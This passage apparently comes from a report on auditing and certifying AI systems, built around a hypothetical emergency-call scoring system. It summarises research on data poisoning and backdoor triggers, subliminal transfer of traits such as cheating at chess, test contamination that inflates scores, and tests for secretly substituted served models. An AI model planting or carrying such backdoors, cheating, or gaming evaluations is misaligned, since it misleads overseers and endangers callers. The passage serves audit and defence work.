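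Bias is harder to see, because every call in a biased collection may have the right label. Suppose 12% of the region's callers speak the local language poorly, but only 2% of the training calls come from such callers. The assessor would have to compare the collection with the dispatch centre's records to notice this. She would also need to know who was calling, which many collections don't record. Autischer and colleagues had to estimate the age, sex and race of the people in their photographs because these weren't recorded.

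### Lists of known illegal files

The best-known search for illegal material examined LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.8 billion links to web images, compiled by the non-profit LAION. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images.

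Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, mainly used tools such as PhotoDNA, which compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse content, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where possible. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. A random sample would have needed about 17 million images for a 95% chance of including at least one of those 1,008.

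LAION withdrew the collection and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It compared the collection with 16.2 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations, along with Thiel's own list, and removed 2,236 links (LAION, 2024). More than half of these were probably already dead. LAION's description of 2,236 as an upper bound is true only of material that the organisations already knew about, because an abuse image that nobody has reported is not on any list.

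Automated filters can flag unknown material, but they miss some illegal images and flag some legal ones. LAION had filtered the collection before its first release, but the illegal links got through, and it concluded that current filters alone were not reliable enough. For the cleaned version, it also removed images that both had suspicious keywords and were rated almost certainly unsafe by a classifier. This removed 65 million images, about 29,000 for every link that matched a list. Classifiers may have improved since, and OpenAI (2026) published documentation for a new one in November 2026.

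A filter for violent language would remove the calls about stabbings and shootings that the emergency-call system most needs to recognise, so its supplier can't discard data as freely as an image generator's developer, who can do without 1% of the training images. Checking the data against lists of known material won't help much either, because nobody keeps fingerprints of medical records that a supplier had no right to use. The assessor therefore has to ask where each batch of calls came from and what permission the supplier had to use it.

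### How few planted documents are enough

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker may want to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in its input. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. That would have made large models safer, because even 0.1% of a very large dataset is a lot of text to plant.

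The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption together in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models, including repetitions, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. These documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase.

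Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for any model. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Planted examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Success depended on the number of planted examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data, even as that grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A few hundred planted calls would therefore still be harmful among the supplier's 200,000.

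The figure of 250 may not hold in every case. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviour. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoning changes with its size and how far its training has progressed. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product.

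Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* on models of up to 4 billion parameters, which they trained to run commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and kept all later training data clean. The largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with the trigger, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. The attack on the largest model still worked occasionally when only 0.0005% of the initial text was poisoned, about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents of the earlier study.

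The poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger. They also did as well as clean models on ordinary ability tests, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size. An assessor who ran only such tests would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

Planted material can also work without a trigger. For a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Daniel Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset and produced harmful models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that in one attack, 2,000 false articles replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, and the model produced 4.8% more harmful content. The increase is modest, but NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place, reports that the most popular open medical benchmarks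 could not detect the poisoned models. Unintentional errors in training data would presumably do similar harm, since a model would learn the same falsehoods from articles whose authors believed them.

### Why a random sample misses them

Suppose 250 planted documents are scattered among 100 million. The chance that a document drawn at random is one of them is 1 in 400,000, so the chance that *n* draws all miss is

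(1 − 1/400,000)^*n*.

The assessor would have to read about 1.2 million documents for a 95% chance of sampling at least one planted document. At a minute each, that is 20,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work. If the collection had a billion documents and the attacker still needed only 250, the assessor would have to read 12 million.

The assessor must also recognise a planted document when she reads it. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a fluent article with a false claim about vaccines may not be, and some of the documents that Hu and colleagues planted read like routine technical notes. If she recognises only half of the planted documents she reads, she needs to read 2.4 million documents.

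If an assessor checks a more realistic random sample of 3,000 documents and finds them all clean, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 documents are bad. A collection of 100 million could still contain almost 100,000 bad documents, about 400 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their attack. Random inspection can therefore measure common faults but can't rule out a small attack.

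### Records of origin

A record of origin lists where each batch of data came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. The assessor can use it mainly to narrow her search. Suppose the records trace 20,000 of the 100 million documents to a source that anyone could edit. If all 250 planted documents are among them, she needs to read only about 240 of the 20,000, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of including a planted one.

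The record should also contain a fingerprint of every file, because the content at a web address can change. LAION computed fingerprints of its images in early 2023, after researchers had shown that an attacker could replace the image behind a link. LAION later used the same fingerprints to check its collection against the lists of abuse images without opening any suspect files.

Knowing which website a text came from is sometimes not enough to judge whether to trust it, because visitors can add their own text, such as comments under a news article. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of text in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 web pages. They then inserted comments into stored copies of such pages, so as not to affect real sites, and ran the copies through the text extraction and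 filters that developers use. About 4% of the planted comments reached the final training data. A record that lists only the newspaper as the source would not distinguish such comments from its articles.

The filters also did little to separate pages with planted comments from pages with natural ones. After text extraction, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters assess the quality of the whole page, which one added comment rarely changes. A developer could avoid much of the problem by removing comments before training, if its records separate them from the main text.

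Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text that favoured one company over its rival. After later training on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models were more vulnerable. The results may differ because a general preference shows up in everyday answers, where later training can correct it, while clean training never activates a hidden trigger. Whatever the reason, the assessor shouldn't assume that a larger model is safer or that later training has removed the problem.

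### Searching the trained model for triggers

Since the data may be too large to read, the assessor can look for the effects of poisoning in the model instead, but she can't try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 125 trillion sequences of three tokens, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years.

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes some methods that detect poisoned models and others that identify the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour. These methods need white-box access and a small set of clean data. A typical search starts with a random phrase and uses the model's internal numbers to alter it step by step so that it changes the output as much as possible. But some odd phrases also strongly affect unpoisoned models, so a suspicious result still needs investigation.

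The search is more practical if the assessor knows where the system will be used. Hu and colleagues used two kinds of trigger: a rare string of symbols, and ordinary file paths that contained a company's name. The ordinary trigger was far more effective and worked even with paths that were not in the planted documents. It is therefore more dangerous, but also easier to find by testing with realistic inputs. For the emergency-call system, the assessor could take 20 life-threatening calls and insert each of the region's 8,000 street names in turn. At three seconds per run, one copy of the system could finish all 160,000 runs in under six days. The assessor should then investigate any street name that consistently lowers the score.

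Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the planted documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) weakens the part of this argument about data. It describes a poisoning attack that survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample, and reports that even someone who knew exactly how the attack worked could not filter it out. The paper recommends that developers also use white-box methods and audit the model after training.

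### Traits passed on through clean-looking data

Draganov and colleagues adapted an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait. Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026, as Hughes reported for the news site Live Science. The researchers made a "teacher" model prefer owls and had it write number sequences. A "student" model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls, although the sequences contained no references to owls.

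Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared starting weights. The change that made the teacher prefer owls also slightly changed which numbers it wrote. Training a student with the same starting weights to imitate those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction, so it acquires the preference too. In their experiments, the trait did not pass between models with different starting weights.

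Later studies disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions that precede each conversation. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them. Before training, it did so in 8.9%. An assessor who tests with different instructions from those the customer uses could therefore miss an inherited trait.

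Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that neither LoRA nor a shared starting point was necessary. They observed the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found some transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design, though it was much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any untreated comparison model, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from a model in the OLMo family to one in the Qwen family. For number sequences, then, the danger is mainly between closely related models.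 The poisoning by Draganov and colleagues, however, worked regardless of which model produced the data and which one learned from it.

The traits can be more serious than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026), one teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never when the name was a man's. Another student, trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. The transfer was partial and varied with the training method. Several of the experiments also gave the student the teacher's probabilities for each possible word, which carry more information than the finished text.

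Reading the data would not have exposed any of this, because the signal was in the statistics of the whole collection and not in any single sequence. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In one family of small models, these still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect.

This matters for the emergency-call supplier if it pays for AI-written practice calls or has another model label its recordings. The record of origin should then include that model's name, version and instructions, and whether it descends from the same language model as the supplier's system. Tang and colleagues add that a teacher model's behaviour does not fully predict what it passes on, so the assessor should also ask about the teacher's training data.

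### Fresh test questions

Leaked test questions make a system look better than it is, though they don't make it behave worse. Suppose the supplier tests its system on 1,000 life-threatening calls, and 600 of them are also in the training data. The system gets all 600 right, but only 98% of the other 400. The overall result is 99.2%, which passes the first requirement, although the system would fail it on new calls. A supplier can contaminate its own test without cheating, for example by training the system every month on the calls it got wrong when some of those calls came from the test set.

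If the assessor has the training data, she can search it for the test calls. A search for identical text misses translations and rewordings, so she should also look for long runs of shared words and for calls with the same time and place.

Testing the system on new calls is a stronger check, and the assessor can do it without seeing the training data. She collects 1,000 life-threatening calls from after the system's training ended and decides in advance that 14 or more scores below 80 would contradict the supplier's claim that 99.2% of such calls score at least 80. The chance of getting 14 or more is only about 3% if the supplier's figure holds for new calls, and about 93% if the true figure is 98%.

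The new calls might be harder. To check, she can run both sets through another system trained on neither. If that system does equally well on both, difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap. She also has to keep the new calls secret and replace them for the next audit, since the supplier could train on any call it has seen.

### When the model's maker will not show its data

The company that made the language model may refuse to show the assessor its training data. The assessor can still ask the supplier to get specific answers under its written agreement with the company. Useful questions include which sources the company used, whether it removed user comments, which lists of illegal files it checked the data against, and which other models generated text for it.

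The company could also search the data itself and tell her only the results. She might send it the test calls and ask how many appear in the collection. To check that the search works, she can add sentences from well-known web pages that any large collection should contain. If the company reports no matches for those either, something is wrong with the search. This check wouldn't show whether the company was lying about the test calls. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive for auditors to see directly, which would have the same weakness if the company controlled the AI.

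The supplier could also build on a model with public training data. LAION points out that the makers of closed models disclose neither their data nor how they compiled it. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was open, so the lack of a similar scandal about a closed dataset is no evidence that it is clean. But if the open model misjudges more cardiac arrests, the dispatch centre may be better off with the closed one.

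Without the data, most of the evidence has to come from the model. The assessor can still use fresh calls and the street-name test, and with white-box access she can search for triggers. She can also check the system's statements against an independent source. The New York team that ran the medical study is developing a way to do this by comparing a model's output with a structured database of medical facts. None of these checks can prove that a model has no backdoor, so the assessor should state on the certificate that she did not examine the language model's training data.

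The supplier can also limit the damage from an undiscovered backdoor. For example, a simple rule outside the language model could give a score of at least 80 to any call whose transcript includes a report that someone isn't breathing. No trigger in the language model could override that rule, though it would not help a caller who describes the emergency in words the rule doesn't cover.

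## What output sampling shows after approval

Some faults get past every check before approval because nobody thought to test for them or because the system's inputs change later. An assessor can look for these faults by output sampling, which means checking a sample of the system's outputs from real use. This also avoids the problem of systems recognising that they are being tested. But the assessor learns about a failure only after it has affected someone.

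### Drawing the sample and protecting the log

The assessor of the hypothetical emergency-call system should draw the sample herself, since the supplier could leave out embarrassing calls. She also needs a log that the supplier can't edit without detection once it knows which calls she wants. The log would contain every call's score, time and software version. At midnight, the supplier could send her a digital fingerprint of the day's log, and she would pick calls at random only after receiving it.

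The fingerprint has to cover the log's content, not just its size, because changing a score from 30 to 85 leaves the file the same length. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a survey in which 298 web pages changed between readings and 294 of them kept the same length.

A fingerprint cannot expose a false score that the supplier enters before midnight. The dispatch centre can save what appeared on its dispatchers' screens so that the assessor can check it against the log. The centre should also provide the recordings from its own telephone system.

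### Who judges the calls, and what they may hear

A panel of emergency doctors listens to each selected call and decides how urgent it was. The doctors shouldn't see the system's score, which might influence them. They should also give a first verdict before learning what happened to the patient, since a call sounds more alarming to someone who knows that the patient died.

Doctors are expensive, so the assessor may want AI models to review more calls. The difficulty is that AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics: if the mistakes of *n* reviewers have correlation *ρ*, the group is worth only

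*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. A reviewer built on the same language model as the emergency-call system may also misunderstand the same callers. The assessor should therefore use a different company's model and have doctors check some of the calls that it passes.

Emergency calls contain very private information. The doctors need to hear the symptoms but not the name or address, so the dispatch centre can mask those in the reviewers' copy. The system has already scored the original call, so if a street name triggered a fault, the low score will still be in the log. Disguising the voice is riskier because it could hide breathlessness or slurred speech. The doctors can work on the centre's computers, which record every access, and the centre can delete the copies once the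 supplier has had time to dispute the verdicts.

The law complicates outside checks for bias. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias when other data won't do. But the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, bars any other party from receiving or accessing the data. Read literally, this provision gives the provider no basis for showing such data to an outside assessor. The assessor would need another legal basis, or the provider would have to compare results across groups itself and share only the totals.

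### How many clean outputs are enough

As in the search for planted documents, the chance that *n* random outputs include no wrong one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the share of wrong outputs. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the assessor needs about 30,000 outputs with no failures. If she finds one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of outputs sampled, so she needs about 47,000 outputs.

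If a hypothetical system produces 30,000 scores in three days, doctors would need 2,000 hours to check them all at four minutes each. A sample from three days in July also provides little evidence of how the system would perform on an icy night in January. The bound on the error rate applies only to the period and software version sampled.

### Sampling the gravest calls more heavily

In a 30-day month, the system scores 300,000 calls, of which about 15,000 are life-threatening. If it only just meets the first requirement, 150 of those get a score below 80. A random sample of 1,000 calls has a 61% chance of missing all 150.

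Sampling calls by patient outcome is more efficient. Ambulance crews and hospitals record which patients turned out to be critically ill, so the assessor can draw 1,000 of those patients' calls. If the system only just meets the requirement, about ten of those calls will have dangerously low scores.

Some emergencies never reach those records, for example because a low score meant that no ambulance went. The assessor therefore also samples low-scoring calls, particularly those with a warning sign, such as a dispatcher who overrode the score or a caller who rang again within the hour. Suppose 280,000 calls scored below 80, and 10,000 of them have such a sign. She checks 2,000 of the 10,000 and 1,000 of the other 270,000. She then has to weight the results, because she sampled the two groups at different rates. The estimated number of failures is the sum, over the groups, of

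(calls in the group ÷ calls checked) × failures found.

Each failure found in the sample counts as 5 if the call had a warning sign and as 270 if it did not. If the sample contains 12 failures with a warning sign and none without, the estimate is 60 failures for the month. However, finding no failures in 1,000 calls without a warning sign rules out only a failure rate above 3 in 1,000, so there could still be about 810 failures among all 270,000 such calls. After a year of samples with no failures among these calls, that upper limit would fall to about 68 a month, but only if all twelve versions of the software behaved alike.

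### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

When failures are rare, reviewers' false alarms can outnumber the real failures. The correction depends on the reviewers' sensitivity (the share of wrong outputs that they mark as wrong) and their specificity (the share of right outputs that they mark as right):

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 mark 2% of outputs as wrong, the true error rate is about 1.1%. Of 10,000 outputs, about 112 are wrong, and the reviewers catch 101 of them. They also mark 99 of the 9,888 correct outputs as wrong, which brings the total marked to 200.

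The assessor can measure the reviewers' accuracy by mixing in calls whose right answer is well established, such as cardiac arrests that a hospital confirmed. She has to measure specificity precisely. If it were 0.985 instead of 0.99, the true rate would be 0.6%, and at 0.995 it would be 1.7%. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 calls that the system scored correctly.

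These mistakes also make it harder to find 30,000 clean outputs. Reviewers with a specificity of 0.99 would mark about 300 outputs as wrong even if the system were perfect. If a second doctor checks every marked output, and the two doctors' mistakes are independent, only about three false alarms remain for the panel to discuss. But a real failure then counts only if both doctors notice it, which lowers the sensitivity to 81% and raises the number of outputs needed to about 37,000. In practice, doctors tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so the second check removes fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

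### A monthly plan for the emergency-call system

The thresholds in this plan are invented.

| When | Check | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Compare the log with its fingerprint and with the telephone system's records | A changed entry, or a missing call that nobody can explain |
| With every new version | Replay 1,000 recorded calls and compare the scores with those of the approved version | Clearly more scores fall below 80 than rise above it |
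| Every month | Check 1,000 calls from patients who proved critically ill | 13 or more scores below 80 |
| Every month | Check 3,000 low-scoring calls, mostly ones with warning signs | Several failures of the same kind |
| Every six months | Compare over 2,000 life-threatening calls from fluent callers with as many from non-fluent callers | A gap of more than one percentage point that chance doesn't explain |

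The monthly checks cover 4,000 calls and take about 270 hours of doctors' time. A supplier with a turnover of €20 million could afford this but would notice the cost.

The assessor plots the monthly result for critically ill patients on a control chart, a graph with a line for the expected value and a limit that chance alone should rarely exceed. The supplier's approved system scored 99.2% of life-threatening calls correctly, so she expects 8 low scores per 1,000. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the expected value:

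8 + 3 × √(1,000 × 0.008 × 0.992) ≈ 16.5.

Seventeen or more low scores therefore count as a signal. The table gives the chance of a signal for different true rates.

| True share of low scores | Chance of a signal in one month | Chance of at least one in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (as approved) | 0.4% | 1% |
| 1% (just meets the requirement) | 3% | 8% |
| 1.5% | 34% | 71% |
| 2% | 78% | 99% |

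The chart quickly detects a system that has become much worse, but it can take months to detect one that has become only just unacceptable. A lower warning threshold helps. At 13 low scores, the supplier has a week to explain the result, and the assessor doubles the next sample. An unchanged system would trigger this warning by chance about once every 16 months.

A rule could require suspension after 17 low scores in a month, an altered log, or the use of an unapproved model. The supplier could then go back to the last approved version while it looks for the cause, instead of switching the system off at once. The AI Act takes a similar approach for systems that notified bodies certify. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a notified body that finds a system no longer compliant must suspend,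 withdraw or restrict its certificate, in proportion to the problem. This does not apply if the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets.

### When a change ends the approval

A certificate can lose its value without any misconduct. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe an April 2025 update in which OpenAI made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI reversed the change within four days. The model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still held.

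The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a system is substantially modified. A modification is substantial if it is made after sale, was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. The Act's preamble gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that do.

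Applied to the emergency-call system, these rules might work as follows. They don't apply yet, so nobody has tested these readings in practice.

| Change | Under the AI Act | What a voluntary certificate could say |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining within limits set at approval | Probably no new assessment | Stays valid if the replayed calls pass |
| A different language model | New assessment, if the supplier had not planned the change and it affects compliance | Lapses until the assessor has repeated the main tests |
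| New instructions for the model, or a new tool that looks up patients' records | Depends on whether the change affects compliance | Lapses until the assessor has repeated the tests concerned |
| Use for fire calls as well as medical ones | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes | Doesn't cover fire calls |
| Many new callers who speak another language | None, because the system itself hasn't changed | Suspended if the scores for these callers become too inaccurate |

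The definition gives a supplier a reason to foresee as much as possible. A plan for "monthly improvements" could cover almost anything. An outside certifier could insist on a measurable limit, such as allowing no update to move more than 2% of the replayed calls across the score of 80. Under internal control, the supplier sets the limits and judges whether it has kept to them.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) shows how hard that judgement can be with the example of a hospital that uses an AI system to sort emergency patients. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds rules against age bias and changes how the system explains itself. The hospital's own engineers also modify it without the provider's oversight. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system, but many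 doctors disagree.

Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only while it keeps its function, the set of properties that make it trustworthy, and the degree to which it has them. By that test, the hospital's system has become a new one, unless the provider had determined the changes in advance. The test is useful because it shows that accuracy alone can't establish whether a system is still the same. But an assessor would have to add tolerances, since no updated system performs exactly as before. Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test of its own for whether two copies in use at the same time count as one system. If twelve dispatch centres run the emergency-call software with different settings, finding no problems in a sample of one centre's outputs may reveal little about the others.

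Brundage and colleagues recommend checking more often the things that change faster. An auditor would examine a company's management and safety culture periodically, review the system after a major release or incident, and monitor its configuration and behaviour automatically and continuously. For a small supplier, the daily log check and the replayed calls would be a cheap version of that.

### What the AI Act requires after sale

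The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run "post-market monitoring", collecting and reviewing experience from use to see whether the system needs correction. The definition sets no sample size. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for providers' monitoring plans, but the 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template. Both are due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules start to apply to emergency-call systems.

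A provider must also report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before it informs the authorities. A provider with monthly releases should therefore keep a working copy of every version.

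These duties depend on someone connecting the harm with the software, which callers and their families can rarely do. A sample that starts from patients' records would reveal a dangerously low score, and the supplier's reporting deadline would then start.

Even if a system complies with the Act, the authority must require the provider to remove any risk that it still poses to people.

### Whether the served model is the approved one

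Everything so far holds only if callers get the model the assessor approved. A company that serves a model over the internet can change it without telling anyone, for example by storing its weights less precisely to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for such changes that uses only the model's output.

The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under suspicion, and collects several responses to each. She then measures the similarity of two responses by counting the positions at which they have the same character. The test statistic is

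average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the suspect set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

To compare two sets of responses, an assessor adds the average number of matching positions within each set and subtracts twice the average between the sets. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same model. If responses match in 12 positions on average within each set but only 9 between the sets, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To test whether that is more than chance, the assessor shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time. If the original result exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the models differ.

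In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten responses to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, who co-wrote the paper, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that the company did not learn of the results before publication.

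A difference in outputs does not necessarily mean that the system has become worse. In a programming task, larger differences were only moderately correlated with larger gaps in accuracy. An assessor who finds a difference should treat it as a reason to repeat the accuracy tests.

Later tests address weaknesses in this one. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues, which draws one response from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks whether the service's response ranks among the local ones as expected by chance. *DiFR* contrasts both methods with checks in which the service and the local copy use the same random seed. If the service is running the same model, the two should then produce nearly the same text, so the auditor can check individual responses.

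A company could also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for this by calculating how surprising each response would be if the claimed model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings make all responses somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for this shift across the whole batch. It then counts the responses that are still far too surprising.

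With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* had a false-positive rate of at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. When another model answered 10% of the requests, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the tests by Gao and Zhu detected nothing in the same comparison, though TokenRhythm made the adaptations. In one setting that imitated ordinary use, however, *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% share of responses from the previous release of the same model, which a careless company might leave running.

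*API-TAIL* also needs the model's weights, which the emergency-call assessor doesn't have. For closed models, *KBF* (2026) compares the limits of the suspect service's knowledge with those of the developer's official service. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which software tools each service selects for a task, and it detected the substitution in all 630 model pairs tested. It also cites a survey of 17 resellers in which 45.8% of the services failed an identity check. In one case, a far smaller model answered under the name GPT-5. A supplier that buys its language model from a reseller therefore has good reason to run such a test.

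Buying directly from the developer instead of a reseller doesn't solve the problem, because the official service can change too. OpenAI attached to each response an identifier for the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026 and collected 69,600 identifiers. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different identifiers, even the names with a fixed date, which should refer to a frozen version. The identifiers may reflect changes in hardware or serving software, so this doesn't prove that the weights changed. But an assessor who relied on them to detect changes would have to investigate almost constantly.

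The developer can provide more reliable evidence by running the model on protected hardware that signs each response together with a fingerprint of the exact configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis note that this requires the developer's cooperation and considerable investment. External tests require neither, but a developer that recognises the test prompts can prepare for them.

For the emergency-call system, the replayed calls are a practical substitute. Suppose that after an update, 30 of the 1,000 calls fall below the score of 80 and 10 rise above it. If the update had made no overall difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The assessor can see that the system has become less cautious without knowing what changed in the language model. She should keep these calls as secret as her other test calls and send them mixed in with ordinary traffic.

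### The Danish trial of cardiac-arrest alerts

A system can pass all these checks without helping anyone. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested an AI system that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and warned the dispatcher when it suspected a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers miss up to 25% of cardiac arrests, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review.

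From September 2018 to December 2019, a computer randomly decided whether the dispatcher would see the warning on each of 5,242 calls. Blomberg and colleagues then used the national cardiac arrest registry to find out which patients really had an arrest. After further exclusions, 654 calls remained. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the warning and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

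Across all the calls it processed, the software identified 85.0% of cardiac arrests, close to the 84.1% it identified in an earlier study of recorded calls. Dispatchers identified 77.5%. In 22 of the 318 arrests with a visible warning, the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest, but an audit of the software's outputs alone would count those 22 cases as successes.

The dispatchers had some reason to doubt the warnings, because more than four in five were false. Following every warning would have led them to recognise 54 more arrests, but would also have required 1,519 more emergency ambulance trips, about 28 for each additional arrest. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out that the system also provided no reasons for its warnings. Blomberg and colleagues think in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers better.

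The warnings may still have helped, since the trial's results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points in recognition to a gain of about 7. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a difference of 10 points, but dispatchers without the warning already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5. Dispatchers may also have learned from the warnings they saw and become better at the calls without one.

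Overloaded servers caused another failure that a sample of outputs would miss. During the trial, the software processed only about 75% of the calls that Copenhagen received. The unprocessed calls left no output to sample, and a system can have an excellent record on the rest. The assessor of the emergency-call system therefore has to check the log against the telephone records.

She should also record what the dispatcher did after each score. If dispatchers send ambulances just as quickly when the score is wrong, they may be ignoring it. To measure the effect properly, the dispatch centre could hide the score on a random share of calls, as the Danish team hid its warnings, at least while nobody knows whether the scores help. She could also use the result to judge how much harm a suspension would do. It would do little if dispatchers ignore the scores, but if the scores help them find emergencies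 they would otherwise miss, suspending a system with 2% dangerous scores could do more harm than leaving it on.

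## What food-safety inspection shows

Food inspectors have long worked under limits like those of the emergency-call assessor. They can examine only a small part of what a factory makes, and a fault may go unnoticed until people fall ill. Brundage and colleagues list food supply chains among the systems that get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does. Even so, several food companies have caused deadly outbreaks soon after private auditors gave them excellent scores.

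### Control points, inspections and audits

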